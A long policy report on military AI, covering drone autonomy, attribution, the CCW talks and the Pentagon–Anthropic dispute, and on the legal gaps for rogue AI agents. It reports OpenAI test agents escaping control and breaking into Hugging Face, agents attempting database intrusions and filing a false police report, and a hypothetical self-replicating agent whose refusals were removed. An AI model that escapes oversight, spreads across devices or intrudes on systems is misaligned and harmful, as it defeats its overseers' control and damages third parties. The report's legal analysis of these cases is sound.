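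The wreckage could not settle the dispute, because a Kargu-2 would leave the same motors and casing whether or not a human had approved its attack. Investigators would need the drone's software and settings, a surviving record of the flight, or testimony from its operators, and the panel published none of these. After five years, an autonomous attack in Libya still seems possible, but nobody has proved it.

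### Guidance modules in Ukraine

Far more evidence has come out of Ukraine, where both sides use cheap drones that a pilot flies into the target while watching live video. The video often breaks up in the last seconds because the drone has dropped too low for the radio signal or come near a jammer. Companies sell small add-on computers that can guide the drone through those seconds. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way.

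Such modules were rare in 2024. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a contract with the Pentagon to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance modules by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million piloted attack drones in 2025, so Auterion's order would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other companies also supply modules, so the true share is higher. A contract doesn't show how many modules soldiers fitted to drones or how many of those drones hit a target.

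Bondar reports that software guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone has the same chance *p* of a hit, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. That is almost seven drones at 15% and about 1.3 at 75%, which explains why soldiers would pay extra for a guidance module. The percentages are uncertain because they come from the people who make and promote the technology, and nobody has published a trial that compares similar pilots and targets. In 2024, Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, also gave a figure of about 80% with AI, but he put ordinary pilots at 30–50%, which would make the benefit much smaller.

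Final guidance is well documented, and it leaves the choice of target to a person. Claims that drones in Ukraine also choose targets are harder to check. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its drones had made a small number of attacks without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukraine's intelligence service was describing an enemy's weapon. Bondar found in early 2025 that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield and that people still decided whether to attack. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield", without distinguishing between final guidance and choosing targets.

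The distinction between following a target and selecting one may not last, because a drone that can follow a truck already carries a camera and a computer that processes its pictures. Selecting targets reliably is a harder software problem than following an object, but a maker that solved it could add the ability in an update. A government that supplied modules for final guidance might then have supplied the hardware for drones that select their own targets.

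### Tracing an attack from wreckage

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. The Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen and was at war with Saudi Arabia, said it had attacked with ten drones. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

Investigators started with the debris. Four days after the attack, Saudi officials displayed the remains of what they said were 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. Ten drones could not account for this, so the Houthi claim was already doubtful. A UN panel of experts on Yemen then considered whether the weapons could have come from Yemen at all. Engineers can estimate a weapon's range from its engine, its size and the fuel it could carry. If a target lies at distance *d*, a weapon with maximum range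 *R* has to fly a path of length *L* such that

*d* ≤ *L* ≤ *R*.

Houthi territory was more than 1,000 km from Abqaiq. The panel judged that neither the drones nor the missiles had enough range to fly that far, and an indirect route would have been even longer. The damage also suggested that the weapons had come from the north rather than from Yemen in the south. Direction is weaker evidence than range because both kinds of weapon can turn in flight, but here it was consistent with the range evidence. In January 2020 the panel concluded that the Houthis were unlikely to have been responsible.

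Ruling out the Houthis still left open who had fired. The area within several hundred kilometres of Abqaiq includes parts of Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and the Gulf. To narrow the possibilities, investigators compared the wreckage with weapons of known design. UN staff reported in December 2019 that they could not yet confirm that the weapons were Iranian. In June 2020 they concluded that the cruise missiles, or parts of them, were of Iranian origin. An allied militia could still have fired an Iranian missile, with or without Iran's approval. Britain, France and Germany had already concluded in September 2019 that Iran was responsible, because they saw no other plausible explanation. In terms of Lin's three layers of attribution, the physical evidence was strong on which machines had carried out the attack but gave little indication of who had launched them. The conclusion about Iran's responsibility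 also relied on intelligence and a judgment about motive.

### What autonomy and commercial parts take away

A remotely piloted drone exchanges signals with its operator. Armies can locate the source of those signals, and a recording of them might show who gave the order to attack. A weapon that needs no link after launch doesn't leave this evidence. Its memory may hold a route or a description of its targets, but the attacker can encrypt that data, and the explosion may destroy it. The Abqaiq weapons already flew to fixed targets without a pilot. If a weapon chose among targets, investigators could also no longer assume that its operators had meant to hit whatever it hit.

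Commercial parts make it harder to trace a weapon to the state that used it. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found that US-based companies had made 82% of the components. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U contained mostly Chinese parts and an American computer module. The country where a part was made does not identify the attacker. Serial numbers can lead investigators from a chip to its distributor and perhaps to a smuggler, which helps enforce sanctions but may not reveal who launched the drone.

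Cheap drones are also less distinctive than missiles. Investigators could recognise an Iranian missile because few organisations can build one and each has its own design, but two armies, a militia and a criminal gang might all use the same hobby motors and free flight software. Unlike a civilian drone, a military one has no reason to broadcast a Remote ID signal. Investigators can still learn from custom parts, explosives, repeated building habits and other wreckage from the same workshop. But range is less useful as evidence with short-range drones, because an attacker can smuggle one into the victim's country and launch it from a field near the target.

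### When a state is responsible

International lawyers mostly rely on articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

The first requirement is easy to meet when an army uses an autonomous weapon. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a soldier switched off a weapon's approval step against orders, that act would still be attributed to the state. The same is true when software helps choose the target, because the soldiers who activated the weapon belong to the army.

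Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what a private group does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and supplying weapons does not by itself meet that test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for arming, training and financing the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but not for everything the rebels did, because it had not exercised "effective control" over the operations in question. The Yugoslavia tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but the International Court kept to its stricter test in 2007. If Iranian forces fired on Abqaiq, Iran was responsible under Article 4. If a militia fired Iranian missiles on its own initiative, Iran would probably not be responsible for the attack itself, though supplying the missiles might have broken other rules.

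When an army's own weapon kills civilians by mistake, it is easier to attribute the deaths to the state than to show that the state broke the law. The law of war forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, but not every civilian death is unlawful. Suppose a weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck. If its commanders knew it often made this mistake, they probably failed to take the required precautions. If the weapon had passed thorough tests and the error was unforeseeable, the state might not have broken the law, and the victims' families might have no claim.

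### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a highly autonomous weapon commits a war crime, there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame. He starts from just-war theorists' condition that someone must be answerable for the people killed in war. An army that doesn't care who is answerable fails to treat its enemies, and the civilians it endangers, as people whose deaths need justifying. Sparrow then considers who might answer for the weapon's crime.

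An autonomous weapon's designers might be responsible when it attacks the wrong targets, but if they warned the army that this could happen, the army accepted the risk. Sparrow adds that the more a machine learns and decides for itself, the less its designers can predict or control it, so blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the weapon's deployment but didn't choose its target and couldn't have known what it would choose. The machine did choose, but blaming it makes no sense unless people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but can't properly be blamed. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because the designers, the commander and the machine can't be held responsible.

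The argument depends on a machine whose choices nobody can properly foresee. It doesn't apply to final guidance, where the pilot picks the truck, and it applies only weakly to a weapon that attacks one kind of radar in one area for an hour. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), goes further and denies that the machine makes decisions. He argues that its behaviour carries out choices people made when they designed and deployed it, so those people remain responsible however complicated the program is. This reply works well for a program with explicit rules but is less convincing for a system trained on millions of images, because its designers chose the training but may be unable to say why it mistook a bus for a truck.

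A commander can also be at fault for taking the risk. People who release a dangerous animal in a crowd are to blame for the injuries even though they didn't choose the victims, and the same seems true of a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon in a town. Sparrow rejects the comparison with other risky weapons because the machine's own choice comes between the order and the death. But the commander knew the machine would choose, which seems like a reason for more blame.

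The hardest case is a weapon whose risks are low, well tested and openly accepted. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare it to a bridge. Engineers build to an agreed safety standard, and if a bridge that meets it still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, but that doesn't make building bridges wrong. They argue that the moral issue is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that governments have a duty to set and enforce the standard. This is the strongest reply because they accept that there can be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this rules the weapon out. Its weak point is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas civilians in an enemy's city bear the weapon's risks and had no say in the standard.

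The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay compensation for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. That would help the families of the people on the bus, though Sparrow could fairly answer that compensating them is different from holding someone to blame.

On balance, the difficulty Sparrow identifies is real but does not justify banning every autonomous weapon. A removable approval step may even make blame easier to assign, because someone has to decide to switch it off. But it is hard to prove who did if the army controls the only records and keeps them secret.

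### The UN talks and their outcome in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

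The group's mandate was due for renewal at the treaty's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Seven countries wanted negotiations to produce a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed allowing an extra year, with 15 days of negotiation each year in 2027 and 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, a few days after Schialer's draft came out.

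Countries at the conference were far apart, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol, arguing that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes them as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

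In its earlier papers to the expert group, China took a position between these camps. It has supported banning a narrow class of weapons, with features such as operating without any human intervention and being impossible to stop once launched. A weapon with an off switch could fall outside such a ban, even if its owners never meant to use the switch.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed text changed during the talks. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on delegates' reports from closed meetings. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority then backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all the proposal's main terms were in dispute. On Friday night, the treaty's supporters agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument", which would have binding and non-binding elements. At about two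 in the morning, the draft still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to that wording too, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument by consensus, and the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Thöni is right to a small extent, since elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating elements of one. But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028, so the conference postponed the main disagreement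 without narrowing it.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments agreed the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way, though neither the United States nor Russia joined them. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would let willing states act without waiting for those two countries, and it might make the weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build them in large numbers.

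A treaty requiring human approval would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a weapon that requires approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. It would be easier to check rules on where armies may use such weapons, or rules requiring them to keep records that investigators can examine after an attack.

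### The Pentagon and a limit written into a contract

The American dispute over Anthropic's model Claude concerns a safety limit that existed only in a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the military was using the model.

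In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. His alternative threat was to use emergency powers to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

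Hegseth argued for the Pentagon that elected leaders and the commanders under them, rather than a company, should decide how the military fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about a system that missions depend on.

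Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs.

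The fear of sabotage depended on whether Anthropic could disable a model after delivering it. The California court found undisputed evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a delivered model, and the government backed away from its claim of a backdoor. The concern about needing permission during an operation is more substantial, because a commander might reasonably not want to call a company in an emergency. However, the contract gave Anthropic no way to stop a commander who went ahead without calling.

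Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the government issued two designations under different laws. The courts have reached opposite results on them.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
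| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

The California court held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. It noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. It stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

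On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Meanwhile the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

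Neither court had to decide whether a model like Claude should take part in autonomous attacks. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the two restrictions, because the Pentagon could buy from a company that doesn't ask for them. In January Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. Using an open-weight model would not require negotiating a military contract.

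## What existing law and company rules cover

A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. Statutes apply more widely, but most that could cover a self-replicating agent place duties on a person or company that the authorities can identify.

Suppose that in March 2027 internet providers find an AI agent spreading over TV boxes and home routers in Germany, Britain, California and New York. It runs on a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model split across groups of devices. A company outside Europe and the United States published the original weights under a free licence in mid-2026. An unidentified person has since trained out the model's refusals, and another unidentified person, or perhaps the same one, has released the agent.

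### Criminal law and the intent to get in

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). GovInfo's text of section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences of damaging a computer, which differ mainly in the state of mind prosecutors must prove.

| Offence | What the person did | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly sent a program, code or command | Intended it | 10 years |
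| (B) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Was reckless about it | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | None required | 1 year |

The two higher maximums depend on how much harm the person did. Damaging ten computers within a year is enough, and a worm would easily do that.

The leading case on worms is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on 2 November 1988 to demonstrate how poor network security was. He launched it from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. He wanted it to spread widely but use little computing time, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. An administrator could have blocked it by making a machine falsely answer yes. Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every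 seventh time it received a yes.

Morris badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. A machine that reported 70 times that it already had a copy would end up with ten extra copies. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

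Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended to cause the loss as well as to gain unauthorized access. The statute used "intentionally" once, before the phrase about access, and he claimed it applied to the phrase about damage too. The 1984 version had "knowingly" before both phrases. Because Congress had since dropped the second one, the court held that only the access had to be intentional. It also rejected his argument that he had merely exceeded his access as a user of several university computers, because the worm exploited flaws and guessed passwords to enter machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

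If investigators found the person who released the agent in the invented case, that person could not defend themselves under *Morris* by saying they expected the agent to stop after a few devices, because offence (C) still requires no particular state of mind about the damage.

The person who trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests is harder to convict if someone else released the agent. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that convicting someone of helping with another person's crime usually requires proof of specific intent, a higher standard than applies to committing many crimes directly. Uploading an altered model for anyone to use would probably not meet that standard without evidence that the uploader wanted to help with an attack. The company that published the original weights is even less directly involved in the crime.

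### When nobody meant to break in

An agent could also spread without anyone releasing a worm. A small business might give it an ordinary job, such as keeping servers running, and the agent might start copying itself to other people's devices to do that job. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent need not act with malicious intent.

*Morris* helps the business. According to a Senate report the court quoted, Congress changed the mental state required for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A business that carelessly let an agent loose seems to be the kind of defendant Congress wanted to leave out.

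Some lawyers think prosecutors could overcome this obstacle. Discussing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off, on a system with some connection to the internet, could count as reckless under offence (B). But recklessness in that offence concerns the damage, and prosecutors must still prove that someone intentionally accessed the computer. OpenAI's models were told to hack, but the San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes that "They were not told to leave the building", which makes intentional access difficult to prove.

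The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on, *Morris* and a 2021 case in Georgia, don't fill this gap. In the Georgia case, Porsche had sent cars a remote software update that caused unintended damage, and the court let the claim go ahead. Morris and Porsche both intended to access the machines involved. Neither case concerned a program that independently selected and entered a system its owner had never thought of.

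Prosecutors might have more success with wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts that would make the conduct a crime. A company that switched off its alerts to avoid hearing about break-ins would be at risk. So would a company that learned its agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue, since it could hardly call the access inadvertent after that. Being slow to read the logs is probably not enough.

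In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had broken the CFAA by entering customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the user who directs an agent, not the company that made it, "accesses" the website. The court left open claims under contract law or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that Perplexity's agents were working for human users. A replica three hops from the original machine has no user directing it, so the ruling does not identify anyone who accessed the machine it reached.

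In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies now face legal risks they did not face a few months earlier. The order may well lead to more prosecutions, but an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

Other countries have similar gaps. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers reckless damage only if the person knew that their act was unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should itself be an offence. Such an offence would cover a careless business but would not help against an unknown attacker, whose conduct is already criminal. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise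 only intentional access. It would help more with the investigation, because it obliges members to preserve computer evidence for one another.

### The EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists possible dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including risks from "models of making copies of themselves or ‘self-replicating’". A recital explains a law's purpose but imposes no duty by itself. Articles 53 and 55 impose the duties on the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

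Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

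where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. If the developer in the invented case trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, then *C* is about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 5.4 × 10^24. That is roughly half the threshold. The model counts as general-purpose, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23, but the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk.

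The model's provider therefore has only the lighter duties, and is exempt from some of those because it released the model free of charge with all its details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a provider need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, but these duties would not help anyone stop a worm.

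The person who trained out the refusals is even less likely to have duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which here means more than 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Retraining the model on 300 million tokens, the amount of text in the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, would take about 5.4 × 10^19. The attacker would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to count as a provider, and removing refusals usually takes far less text than that. The Commission sensibly wanted ordinary users to be able to adapt models without heavy paperwork, so it chose a high threshold. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change makes a model.

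The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. A model that runs on TV boxes would be very unlikely to qualify on general ability. If the Commission designated it anyway, it could use Article 93 to request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but this would not stop the copies already in use.

The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August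 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if they are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private contractor uses them. If an intelligence service had released the agent for such a purpose, the Act would not apply, and the victims' governments would have to rely on the rules of state responsibility. Investigators who don't know who released the agent can't tell whether the exemption applies.

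### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to much larger models than the one in the invented case.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
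| Training threshold (operations) | 10^25, or designation | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who has the fullest duties | The model's provider | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

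The model's 5.4 × 10^24 operations are about a twentieth of the American threshold, so its developer has no duties under either state's law, however large the company is. The person who altered the model has none either, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first is death or bodily injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, and the second is death or bodily injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to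 get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it fits none of the first three definitions. It might fit the fourth because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether that involved deception and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that quietly infected a million TV boxes might also fall outside all four definitions, even if its model were large enough. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

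Lawmakers had practical reasons for focusing all three laws on developers. Only a few companies can afford to train models large enough to be covered. These companies have addresses, staff and revenue, and they can test a model before anyone else has it. Rules for everyone who retrains a model would cover many thousands of people, nearly all of them harmless, and would be almost impossible to enforce. But a law based on training size misses smaller models, like the one in the Toronto worm, until they cause enough trouble that someone changes the threshold.

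### Replication in the companies' own frameworks

Leading developers promised to watch for self-replication before any law required it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguard levels that became stricter as models became more capable. A model could trigger the third level, ASL-3, by showing early signs of autonomous replication, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of laboratory tasks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control.

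Air and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still treats replication as a binding threshold. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made it a "checkpoint", which triggered further testing but did not automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's framework moved replication to a list of research categories, which do not hold up a release.

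OpenAI said that the dangers it would continue to track must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that their harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Replication seems to meet the last criterion well. In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that the danger was plausible, since the best models still failed many RepliBench tasks. That doubt was harder to defend a year later, after Palisade's results with Claude Opus 4.6.

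Anthropic held in 2024 that a model able to replicate would not necessarily need the stricter safeguards. There is a good argument for this, because self-copying does little harm unless an agent can also break into systems, earn money or do something dangerous once it has spread. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept other thresholds, such as for AI that can automate AI research, and OpenAI also kept one for hacking. A model that could replicate in the wild would probably reach one of those thresholds. But an agent needs only modest hacking skill to spread across devices that have no login, so a separate replication threshold could still give useful warning.

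SB 53 makes these choices matter more because it requires a large developer to follow its published framework but lets the developer set most of the thresholds. California can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but has less to enforce once the company removes that promise. The framework must still address catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't ignore the subject entirely.

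In the invented case the frameworks would make no difference, because they govern only what Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit avoids the problem of criminal intent by relying on two older civil laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to stop a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

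The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but tested them without the protections it gives its public models, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and then missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

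OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). These steps may persuade a judge that a strict court order is unnecessary, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people before the attack. Pointing to competitors with the same problem is not much of a defence either.

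The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its practice. To find a nuisance, the court would have to accept that unsafe testing inside one company threatens a right that the public shares. The agents reached many outside systems, including public code libraries and government websites, which helps the state's case.

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and repay money it gained improperly. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and OpenAI has millions of customers, so the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

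Other officials and groups are using similar laws. State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) said in August that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law as Bonta. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites attempts by agents to break into outside databases and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the state, have had to show that they lost money or property themselves.

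All of these claims depend on a company that ran the agents or made promises about them, and the developer in the invented case did neither. The closest precedent for suing it may be a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held three companies liable for the nuisance of lead paint in people's homes. The companies had lost control of the paint decades earlier, much as a developer loses control of published weights. But the court relied on evidence that they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A developer that published a general-purpose model and forbade attacks in its licence could fairly say it had done nothing similar. The case against it would be stronger if its own tests had shown that the model could run a worm and would not refuse to.

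Victims could also sue defendants whose names they don't know. California's complaint against OpenAI also lists "Does 1–100" as defendants, a standard way to add people later, and Google used the same method to sue the operators of BADBOX 2.0. Such a suit lets the plaintiff demand records from hosting companies and internet providers, which can help identify the person who released the agent. But there is nobody to pay damages until that person is identified.

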